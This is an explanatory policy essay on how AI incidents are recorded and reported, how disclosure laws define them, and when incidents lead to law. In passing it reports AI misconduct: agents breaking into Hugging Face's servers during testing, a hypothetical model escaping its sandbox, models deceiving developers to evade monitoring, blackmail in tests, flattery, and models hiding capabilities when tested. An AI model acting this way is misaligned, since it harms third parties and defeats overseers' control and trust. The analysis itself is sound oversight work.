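Anyone can submit a news story, court filing or other public document to the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide what to add. Under the rules that Atherton and McGregor wrote for them, a new entry needs a specific event, an identifiable AI system that helped to cause it, actual or near harm, and adequate evidence. Editors add later reports about the same event to the existing entry. They file a danger that has not yet led to such an event separately, as an "issue". They record what sources allege and do not rule on whether it is true. On 21 September 2026 the highest entry number on the database's home page was 1,697, which is close to the total unless editors have merged many duplicates.

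The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a much larger collection and uses language models to sort it. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service scans more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. A small OpenAI model discards AI stories that look irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, which did actual harm, and hazards, which plausibly could. The models label each article separately, and the event gets the most common label.

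The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,660 incidents and hazards in early December 2026, up from about 18,935 around 10 November. That is an increase of nearly 30 a day.

Some of those entries are doubtful. On 5 December the monitor listed a romance scam in Taiwan as an incident, although bank staff and police had stopped it before the 81-year-old target lost any money. Under the OECD's own definition, that made it a hazard rather than an incident. The monitor also had two entries for the same fall in the price of Bitcoin, which investors' fears about AI and encryption had helped to cause.

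The monitor also counts warnings as hazards, which is a bigger problem for anyone studying alarm. Its hazards that day included a speech about AI by the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, and a prediction by Jaan Tallinn, an Anthropic investor, that unregulated AI could lead to human extinction. The total therefore rises when prominent people become more worried, even if nothing else has gone wrong.

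### Who caused it, on purpose, and when?

Researchers at MIT use language models to sort the AI Incident Database's entries by cause, among other things. Their causal taxonomy, which comes from the AI risk repository, asks three questions:

- Entity: did a human or an AI system cause the harm?
- Intent: was the harm an expected or an unexpected result of pursuing a goal?
- Timing: did it happen before or after the system was deployed?

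Each question also has an "other" option for unclear cases.

The espionage campaign run with Claude is easy to classify because humans caused it intentionally, after Claude was deployed. The label "human" doesn't show that Claude did most of the work, but it groups the campaign with other cases of misuse, where most people would look for it.

The break-in at Hugging Face is harder to classify. An AI system caused it, and the AI acted intentionally, since the agents broke in as a means to an end. Labelling it "intentional" usefully separates it from accidents such as a car's software misreading a bicycle. But someone who considers OpenAI's intentions instead would label it "unintentional" and group it with those accidents. Labelling the timing "before deployment" would also be misleading, because although OpenAI was still testing the models, they were already acting on another company's servers.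 And labelling the entity "AI" leaves out the people who relaxed the safeguards.

A model can also be misaligned without planning to do harm. ChatGPT was misaligned when OpenAI's training made it flatter its users, but nothing suggests that it was trying to hurt anyone. Its harms would count as unintentional, so a researcher looking for every case of misalignment would have to search the accidents too. Judging intent also means relying on what a model wrote about its reasons, and Anthropic decided that Claude's explanations were poor evidence of what Claude believed during its break-ins.

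MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small test of how well language models classify incidents. Two experts independently classified ten incidents, then agreed on a joint answer for each. On the causal questions, all eight models matched the joint answers more often than the experts had originally matched each other. This is encouraging, but ten incidents are too few to show how the models handle disputed cases.

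The experts agreed much less about how severe the harm was. Their agreement scored 0.31, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Judging whether an incident caused more alarm than its damage justified requires a reasonably reliable measure of the damage.

### Counting what made the news

The AI Incident Database added 148 entries from May to July 2026, which *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) grouped by theme. The largest group was scams and impersonation with 27 entries, followed by political influence with 25 and errors in legal and other formal documents with 19. Robots, vehicles and other physical systems accounted for 18 entries, and AI agents and cybersecurity for 11.

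The roundup warns readers not to treat clusters of entries as a measure of how often harm occurs. For example, 14 of the 25 political entries concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton had noticed reports of manipulated videos around an election there and then searched the local press for older cases. The entries therefore don't show that scams are now the most common harm from AI, or that people are right to worry about them most.

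Atherton and McGregor expect the database to over-represent spectacular events, prominent companies, rich countries and English-language stories, and to under-represent harms that happen inside private organisations or through ordinary administration. The Dutch benefits scandal was one such harm, and for years a database built from news reports would have contained almost nothing about it.

This makes the databases circular as a guide to which incidents deserve alarm. If the press finds rogue agents more alarming than biased software, it will write more about them, and the databases will record more of those incidents. A company that discloses its own failures will also look worse than one that keeps quiet. Even a complete list would need to be compared with how much people use each kind of system, because a thousand errors in a million conversations is a much higher error rate than a thousand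 in a billion.

The types of AI incident that get the most press coverage have changed over time. *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024) grouped the AI Incident Database's news reports by their wording. In 2015 and 2016 the main subject was racism and sexism in search results, with prominent clusters on robots and self-driving cars. By 2019 journalists were writing less about robots and more about systems such as predictive policing, and in 2023 reports about ChatGPT and other generative AI surged. Self-driving cars had a cluster throughout. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD working paper, sorts the monitor's stories into 14 themes and finds that some take up a growing share of coverage, some take up a shrinking share, and others come and go.

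*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) finds that media in six countries prioritise different AI risks. Left- and right-leaning American outlets also differ in which risks they cover and how politicised their language is. But researchers would need a count of harm that doesn't rely on press reports to find out whether the press exaggerates misalignment.

Reading through such a collection can itself be alarming. *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool* (Feffer, Martelaro and Heidari, 2023) describes a class at Carnegie Mellon University in which students explored the database and submitted a missing case. Afterward, the students better understood how severe AI harms are and felt more urgency about safe design and accountability. They had all chosen a course on AI's effects on society, so this is weak evidence about anyone else, but it gives a little support to the idea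 that many small events can together persuade people.

### What companies must report

A reporting law can reveal incidents that no journalist has heard of, if its definition covers them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power. It requires them to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Any of the following counts:

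- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to elicit such deception do not count.

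This law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that, in a single incident, a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or to do over $1 billion of damage to property. The model must also do one of a few listed things, such as carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evade its developer's control.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Amendments brought its definition of a reportable incident close to California's. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 was broader and covered a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, if this gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

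The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as a malfunction or other event that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets deadlines of two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death, and 15 days for harms such as serious damage to property. The code also sets a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, including a cyberattack or a model copying its own weights out of the company.

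### A model that escapes and does little damage

Suppose a model under test finds a gap in its isolated environment. It logs in to another company's server with a leaked password and copies some technical files, and staff stop it an hour later. Nobody is hurt, the files contain no personal data, and the clean-up costs a few thousand dollars.

| Rule | Deadline | Must the developer report it? |
|---|---|---|
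| California's SB 53 | 15 days | Only if the model also deceived its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | Much the same as in California |
| EU AI Act | Without undue delay | Probably not, because the harm is too small |
| EU code of practice | 5 days | Probably, if the breach counts as serious |

New York's shorter deadline applies only if the event meets the definition. The most worrying fact about this escape is that the model chose to attack a stranger. Under the two American laws, that matters only if the model also deceived its developer. Even then, the company could argue that the model was only trying to fool a scoring program, or that the test had invited the behaviour. New York's original wording fits this escape much better.

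A reasonable argument for requiring harm is that officials can check whether someone was injured more easily than whether an event increased the risk of catastrophe, and a vague definition could overwhelm a small office with reports of trivial glitches. But aviation regulators faced the same difficulty and still found a way to collect reports of near misses. If the company whose server the model entered noticed the breach, it might have to report it under other laws.

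The European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in October for details of their models' break-ins, and is preparing formal investigations that could open in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but not tests "in real world conditions". Its drafters had planned field trials in mind, and it is unclear whether an accidental test counts.

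Stanciuc's article cites people familiar with the matter who said that the incidents could instead count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. On that basis, the Commission could punish a company for letting a model escape even if the escape caused too little harm to be a serious incident.

A report to the authorities may not alarm the public. California exempts these reports from its public-records law, and its emergency office will publish only anonymised summaries, once a year from 2027. This should make companies more candid, as anonymity did for pilots. It also means an incident could worry officials a great deal without voters learning which company was involved.

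### Indicators agreed in advance

Another approach is to decide beforehand which developments would be worrying and then watch for them. Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone proposed a method for this in *Artificial Canaries* (2021), named after the birds that warned coal miners of poisonous gas. In their method, experts identify milestones on the way to some transformative use of AI, then draw a diagram with arrows from each milestone to those it would make possible. A milestone with many outgoing arrows is a good canary, because reaching it suggests that several other advances may soon follow. One of their examples was flexible memory, a milestone on the way to AI with broadly human-level abilities.

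In their safety policies, AI companies set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, test new models against them, and promise stronger safeguards for models that reach them. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4, although nobody had been hurt, because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Most headlines about the model that week were about blackmail rather than weapons.

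The best argument for such indicators is that they can lead to action without anyone being harmed or the public being frightened first. They work equally well for dangers that attract little news coverage. Committing in advance also makes an awkward result harder to explain away.

But whoever sets a threshold can usually change it. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the list of dangerous capabilities it tracks, and said it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. About a week before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders its security standard was meant to stop. Some of the companies' reasons may have been good, since a threshold written two years earlier can turn out to be badly designed, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a change fixes a flaw or just suits the company. SB 53 helps a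 little by requiring large developers to publish their policies, follow them, and explain any important change within 30 days, though it still lets them choose the thresholds.

Indicators can also be wrong. Experts may pick a milestone that turns out not to matter, or one too abstract for them to agree whether a model has reached it, as could happen with flexible memory. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere or hide what it can do. Testing can also be dangerous, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed.

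Cremer and Whittlestone wanted early warnings to give the public time to influence how AI develops, but company policies hardly do this. If a regulator set the thresholds after public consultation and independent testers measured the models, a company could not quietly change a threshold that had become inconvenient. The regulator could still set a threshold wrongly, and would need a way to correct it before a model reached it.

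## When alarm turns into law: earlier disasters and the response to AI incidents

Governments agreed on two treaties within five months of the Chernobyl nuclear disaster in 1986, but took more than five years to agree on one after Covid-19, which killed far more people. In December 2026, five months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Congress had passed none of the three bills it was considering to regulate the most advanced AI models. The size of a disaster is a poor guide to how much law follows, and political scientists have tried to work out what matters more.

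### Problems, policies and politics

The best-known account comes from John Kingdon, who interviewed officials, lobbyists and researchers in Washington about health and transport policy in the late 1970s. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he describes three streams that mostly run separately. In the problem stream, people notice that something is wrong, perhaps because of a crisis or an alarming statistic. In the policy stream, specialists spend years working out proposals, often before anyone in power wants them. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of leadership, the national mood and pressure from interest groups. Law can change when all three meet, a moment Kingdon calls a policy window. These windows are short, so someone must have a proposal ready to present as the answer to the problem that has drawn attention.

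In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland defines a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, affects a particular place or community, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at about the same time. The timing matters because officials who hear of an event well before the public have time to prepare a reassuring explanation. A warning shot could meet this definition without doing much damage if it revealed the possibility of greater harm.

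Birkland compared several kinds of disaster. Congress had been arguing about liability for oil spills for about 14 years when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. The spill made the existing proposals much harder to oppose, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year. Hurricanes did far more damage, but few organised groups were demanding better preparation for them, and Congress mostly voted for relief money.

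### What five disasters led to

Writers on AI policy often cite the following five cases. Two of them involve the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body.

| Disaster | Damage | Attribution | Harm across borders | Already in place | Law that followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Partial meltdown, no immediate deaths | Clear | Negligible | A national regulator | Stricter American rules, no treaty |
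| Ozone hole, reported in 1985 | Higher future risk of skin cancer | Suspected, not yet proven | Global | A framework treaty, substitutes in prospect | Montreal Protocol, 1987 |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | About 30 deaths within months, mass resettlement | Clear | Fallout across Europe | The IAEA and its draft guidelines | Two conventions in five months |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Three meltdowns, mass evacuation | Clear | Small | The IAEA and existing conventions | A non-binding international plan, new national laws |
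| Covid-19, from 2019 | At least 15 million extra deaths | Origin disputed | Global | The World Health Organization and its rules | A treaty in 2025 with no direct enforcement powers |

Three Mile Island frightened Americans badly. About 140,000 people left the area, and *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened 12 days earlier. But the accident exposed faults in American training and emergency planning, which the United States could correct by itself. Its longer-lasting influence came through the industry body that American plant operators set up to inspect one another, which operators around the world copied after Chernobyl.

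Chernobyl showed that no general treaty obliged a country to warn others of a nuclear accident. The Soviet Union said nothing in public until workers at a Swedish plant detected the radiation two days later. Diplomats could work from guidelines on notification and mutual help that the IAEA had published in 1984 and 1985, and both Cold War blocs already belonged to the agency. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, proposed an early-warning system in May 1986, when his government needed to look open.

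It also helped that the two conventions required so little. Countries promised to tell others about an accident and to cooperate in providing help, but they did not have to change any reactors. A convention on reactor safety did not come until 1994, and it relies on countries reviewing one another's reports rather than on penalties.

Fukushima received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl, but treaties on warning and assistance already existed by then. Winds carried much of the radioactive material out over the Pacific, so neighbouring countries had less reason to demand new treaties. The remaining gap was in safety standards, and stricter ones would have cost money. The IAEA's members endorsed a voluntary action plan in September 2011. Switzerland later proposed a binding amendment that would have made countries review existing plants against stricter aims. The United States and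 Russia were among the countries that opposed it, and in 2015 governments adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

Fukushima had much more effect within some countries than on international treaties, so counting only treaties would miss much of the response. Japan replaced its nuclear regulator, and Germany passed a law to close all its nuclear plants.

Covid-19 shows that even global harm and an established institution, the World Health Organization (WHO), may not be enough to get countries to agree on new rules. In negotiations over the WHO pandemic treaty, governments disagreed about who should get vaccines and what countries that share virus samples should receive in return. The dispute over the origin of the virus added to the mistrust between China and the United States, and the United States did not join the treaty.

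### The risk of choosing cases to fit

The table's five cases are too few to show that clear attribution, harm across borders, a trusted institution and a ready proposal together produce a treaty. With this many conditions, a writer who already knows what happened can nearly always find a combination that fits. The grading is also flexible. The World Health Organization counts as an institution "in place" for Covid-19, but someone explaining the slow treaty could as easily call it too weak to count.

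The ozone hole doesn't fit the recipe well, because governments acted before scientists had clearly established the cause of the hole that had alarmed the public. They signed the Montreal Protocol, which restricts chlorofluorocarbons, on 16 September 1987. About two weeks later, scientists announced the results of a flight campaign that firmly tied the hole to these chemicals. Diplomats did have other evidence when they signed, since theories about the chemicals went back to 1974.

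People also remember these cases, often because changes followed. A fair test would include the many accidents that changed nothing, as Birkland tried to do by studying whole classes of disaster, and agreements that needed no disaster, such as the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. The five cases are useful for identifying obstacles to a law on AI, but they are not enough to estimate the odds of one passing.

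### Eight criteria for a warning shot

In 2026 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with human extinction from AI, proposed a checklist of their own. They were asking when a warning shot would lead to effective action on superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people. Such an event would have to be:

- Likely: it could plausibly happen.
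- Timely: it comes while there is still time to prevent the larger disaster.
- Visceral: it makes a strong impression.
- Sudden: it happens quickly enough to create a shared moment.
- Unexpected: it contradicts what people believed.
- Attributed to AI: people think AI caused it, whether or not they are right.
- Productive of backlash: it turns people against further AI development and does not make them want more AI.
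- Matched by an available response: a worked-out policy exists, with advocates in a position to push for it.

Much of this resembles Birkland's definition with Kingdon's policy stream added, but the requirement for backlash is unusual. MIRI's researchers graded hypothetical events, including an AI-assisted pandemic and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and thought it quite plausible that no warning shot would ever produce an adequate response.

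The table below grades past incidents against the criteria. It omits "likely", which they all pass because they have already happened, and "timely", which is "unclear" for all of them because nobody knows how much time is left. "Backlash" keeps MIRI's meaning, while "response" means a policy for the particular danger the incident exposed. The Tempe crash and the Chinese ship have separate rows because they differ on nearly everything. The grades are judgements, and a reader could reasonably change several of them.

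| Incident | Visceral | Sudden | Unexpected | Attributed to AI | Backlash | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney and the blackmail tests | Pass: threats are easy to picture | Pass: news within days | Unclear: specialists had predicted it | Pass: a model wrote the threats | Fail: users wanted longer chats | Unclear: little in 2023, state bills by 2025 |
| Hugging Face break-in | Unclear: horrifying once explained, but no victims | Pass: one weekend | Pass: it surprised even experts | Pass: OpenAI confirmed it | Unclear: calls to slow down, but senators disagreed | Pass: a shutdown bill already written |
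| Claude espionage campaign | Fail: unnamed victims, little to see | Unclear: reported weeks later | Unclear: new automation, old crime | Unclear: experts disputed Claude's share | Fail: demand for AI defences | Pass: an information-sharing law to renew |
| Tempe crash | Pass: a pedestrian died | Pass: a single moment | Pass: the first such death | Unclear: the driver and Uber shared the blame | Fail: fear of cars, not of AI in general | Unclear: Arizona could stop tests, Congress was stuck |
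| Chinese ship | Fail: nobody boarded it | Fail: reported months later | Unclear: an old kind of error | Unclear: unnamed sources, a careless analyst | Fail: critics mostly blamed people | Fail: no common military standard |
| Dutch benefits scandal | Pass: ruined families | Fail: it took years | Unclear: earlier warnings existed | Fail: people mostly blamed officials | Fail: anger at the government | Pass: the EU was preparing its AI Act |
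| Deaths after chatbot conversations | Pass: children with names and families | Unclear: months of chats, then a lawsuit | Unclear: the second death was less surprising | Pass: families published the messages | Unclear: anger mostly at chatbots for minors | Pass: a California bill already introduced |

The Hugging Face break-in comes closest to passing every test, but the deaths led to a law sooner. California already had a bill on companion chatbots, and its supporters did not have to persuade anyone to stop developing AI. The senators who heard evidence about the break-in could not agree on the much larger question it raised.

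MIRI's criteria follow from its policy goals. Its earlier research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, favours an eventual worldwide halt to frontier AI development, which might have to last for decades. Before then, MIRI wants governments to build an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to stop development on demand. MIRI says this is worthwhile even for people who doubt that a halt is needed yet, but concedes that it would be difficult to implement. An event that only makes people buy better cyber-defences does not bring a halt closer, so MIRI counts it as a failure.

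Someone who wants narrower rules, such as independent audits or liability for damage, could drop the backlash criterion, because the public would have to accept a restriction on AI companies but would not have to oppose the technology. They could also relax "sudden", since the Dutch scandal brought down a government after years of slow harm, and would worry less about "timely" if society can survive and learn from the harm they want to prevent. For someone mainly concerned about misuse, vaccines and better software security are part of the solution. Attribution and an available response would still be necessary, since lawmakers have to know what to regulate and how.

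### Would a warning shot slow a race?

A law usually has to survive the objection that a rival will not obey it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* turns this objection into a mathematical model. Two identical players race to deploy artificial general intelligence. The prize is worth *V*, and the loser gets a share *S* of it, which is close to zero. Deployment costs *I*. The AI is safe with probability *π*. If it is unsafe, both players suffer a catastrophe that costs each of them *D*, no matter who deployed it. The expected payoffs are:

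Leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

Follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

A player deploys once leading is worth at least as much as following. When the two payoffs are set equal, (1 − *π*)*D* is on both sides and cancels, which leaves:

*V* = *I* ÷ ((1 − 2*S*)*π*)

The damage from a catastrophe, *D*, does not affect whether the players race, because each faces the same chance of catastrophe whether it or its rival deploys. If *π* is 0.9, *S* is 0 and *I* is 9, both players will race for any prize worth more than 10, whatever the value of *D*. But deployment has a positive expected payoff only when the prize exceeds about 21 if *D* is 100, or about 121 if *D* is 1,000. For prizes between 10 and those figures, the players race even though the winner's expected payoff is negative. A warning shot that only convinces them that *D* is larger widens this range without slowing either player.

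The algebra is correct, but the result depends heavily on the assumption that the rival will deploy anyway. The paper points out that in a nuclear stand-off a side that holds its fire can expect peace, so the cost of war deters it. Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model players who can still decide whether to race. They find that mutual restraint can be stable if the cost of misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* also concludes that accumulating risks could create conditions for cooperation. A warning shot might therefore lead to restraint if it came before both sides had committed to racing.

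The model also compares both payoffs at the same moment. If one player's restraint delayed the first system by a year, and more safety research was done in that time, the follower would face a smaller risk than the leader and *D* would no longer cancel.

An incident can also reveal how well developers control their models. The Hugging Face break-in was evidence that they have less control than they thought, which means a lower *π* in the race model. If *π* falls from 0.9 to 0.6 in the example, the prize needed to start a race rises from 10 to 15, because deployment is less likely to win anything. This would delay a race only modestly. The incident could even speed it up if each player decides that it proves its rival careless, since a player who trusts its own safety work more than its rival's has an extra reason to deploy first.

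In the paper's model, a warning shot can still matter if it leads governments to change the payoffs. They could require a developer to deposit a large sum and forfeit it for deploying AI without an independent safety certificate. To match what is best for both players together, the potential loss would have to be 2*D*, which nobody could pay if *D* meant global ruin, according to the paper. Governments could instead guarantee the loser a share of the prize, and about 34 per cent would be enough in the example where *D* is 100. Laws like these would slow the race even in this model, provided that they bound both players, but an American liability law would not bind a Chinese company that stays out of American courts.

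### When hurried law aims at the wrong danger

A law passed quickly after an incident can be too narrow. In 1991, after a dog badly injured a six-year-old girl, the British Parliament took about two months to pass the Dangerous Dogs Act. The act banned certain breeds, but dogs of other breeds also bite, and hospital admissions for bites kept rising in later decades. Lawmakers rushing to respond to the Hugging Face incident might likewise regulate hacking tests and overlook models already in use in customers' systems.

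Preparation can also be too narrow. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, note that pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the plans did not allow for a disease that people could spread without having symptoms. In the United States, 12 of the 15 national scenarios used for emergency planning involved terrorism. Mengesha and colleagues warn that without broader planning, governments tend to react to whichever risk is most on people's minds.

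They propose instead to collect a deliberately varied set of AI crises and ask what a government would have to be able to do in each. In a pilot, they rated 13 of 65 such abilities. The abilities to get institutions to act quickly and to work jointly with other countries were useful in most scenarios, under nearly every set of priorities they tried. Some scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system required 12 of the 13 abilities at once. None of the 12 had a substitute, so a single missing legal power could make the whole response fail. Each ability had at most two ratings, so the rankings are only illustrative. Still, this approach lets a government start preparing before anyone agrees which AI disaster is most likely.

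Preparing policies before an incident is a good way to avoid rushed laws, though it does not guarantee good ones. Kingdon observed that people with a favourite proposal look for problems to attach it to. Congress passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the act included surveillance powers that officials had wanted for years. Advocates of an AI halt, liability or more spending on defence could all use the next incident in this way. Debating their proposals openly beforehand makes it easier to tell whether they fit the incident.

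The Montreal Protocol suggests another safeguard. Governments first agreed to halve their use of the main ozone-depleting chemicals, then tightened the limits as evidence and substitutes improved. An AI law could likewise begin with modest duties and have fixed dates for reviewing and tightening them. This works less well if the danger grows too quickly for the reviews to keep up, as MIRI fears.

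### What followed the incidents of 2026

Some changes in 2026 were direct responses to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI paused part of its training and tightened its rules on security alerts, and Senator Hawley opened an investigation and held a hearing. But much of what the federal government did had begun before the break-in.

President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on 2 June, more than a month before the break-in. It set up a voluntary system for the government to examine the most capable models up to 30 days before their release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). The Washington Times (2026) reported that the order expressly said this system must not be read as a licensing requirement. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) linked the order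 to the software weaknesses that models such as Anthropic's Mythos were finding. An alarming ability therefore prompted the White House to act before any alarming incident did, though companies did not have to share anything.

The order gave agencies 60 days for follow-up work. On 29 July, a week after OpenAI's announcement, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) described the testing system as nearly ready, which was roughly on schedule. Officials finished it in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, one of the bills now before Congress, had also almost certainly started work before they heard about OpenAI's agents, because *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) was already describing the bill's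 original version on 27 July.

The cause of the White House's next step is harder to identify. On 29 September Trump announced that the leaders of six companies had signed a voluntary accord to "self-police" (Scripps News, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The companies promised internal controls, outside audits and oversight by their boards. By then the break-in, Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown had all made news, and the Senate's "Rogue AI" hearing was a day away. The timing suggests that public alarm played a part, but not which event mattered most.

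Despite the accord, the vice president said that the administration still preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Within days, Trump also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). His refusal leaves the race model's main assumption, that a rival will press on regardless, largely in place. However, Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force.

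*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in early December to set up internal safety teams, hire external auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards are due by the end of January 2027, when the companies also aim to have independent board committees review their compliance. The pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

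The bills in Congress would go much further. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models:

- The revised FRONTIER Act relies on independent organisations to check models and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
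- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. It is the only one with sponsors from both parties.

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Such liability would change the payoffs in the way needed under the race model. It closely fits the Hugging Face break-in, although Hashim and colleagues do not tie the bill to any single incident. They consider the bill the strongest of the three but object that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. They think politicians have moved within a few months from saying that something must be done to writing laws that address the risks.

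Congress therefore has a recognised problem and several proposals, and the obstacle is politics. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which should help the bills, but Trump could veto them. Kingdon also observed that a policy window can close because people feel they have dealt with the problem. The accord could have that effect, since a company that has hired an auditor by 31 December can tell senators that somebody is already checking its models.
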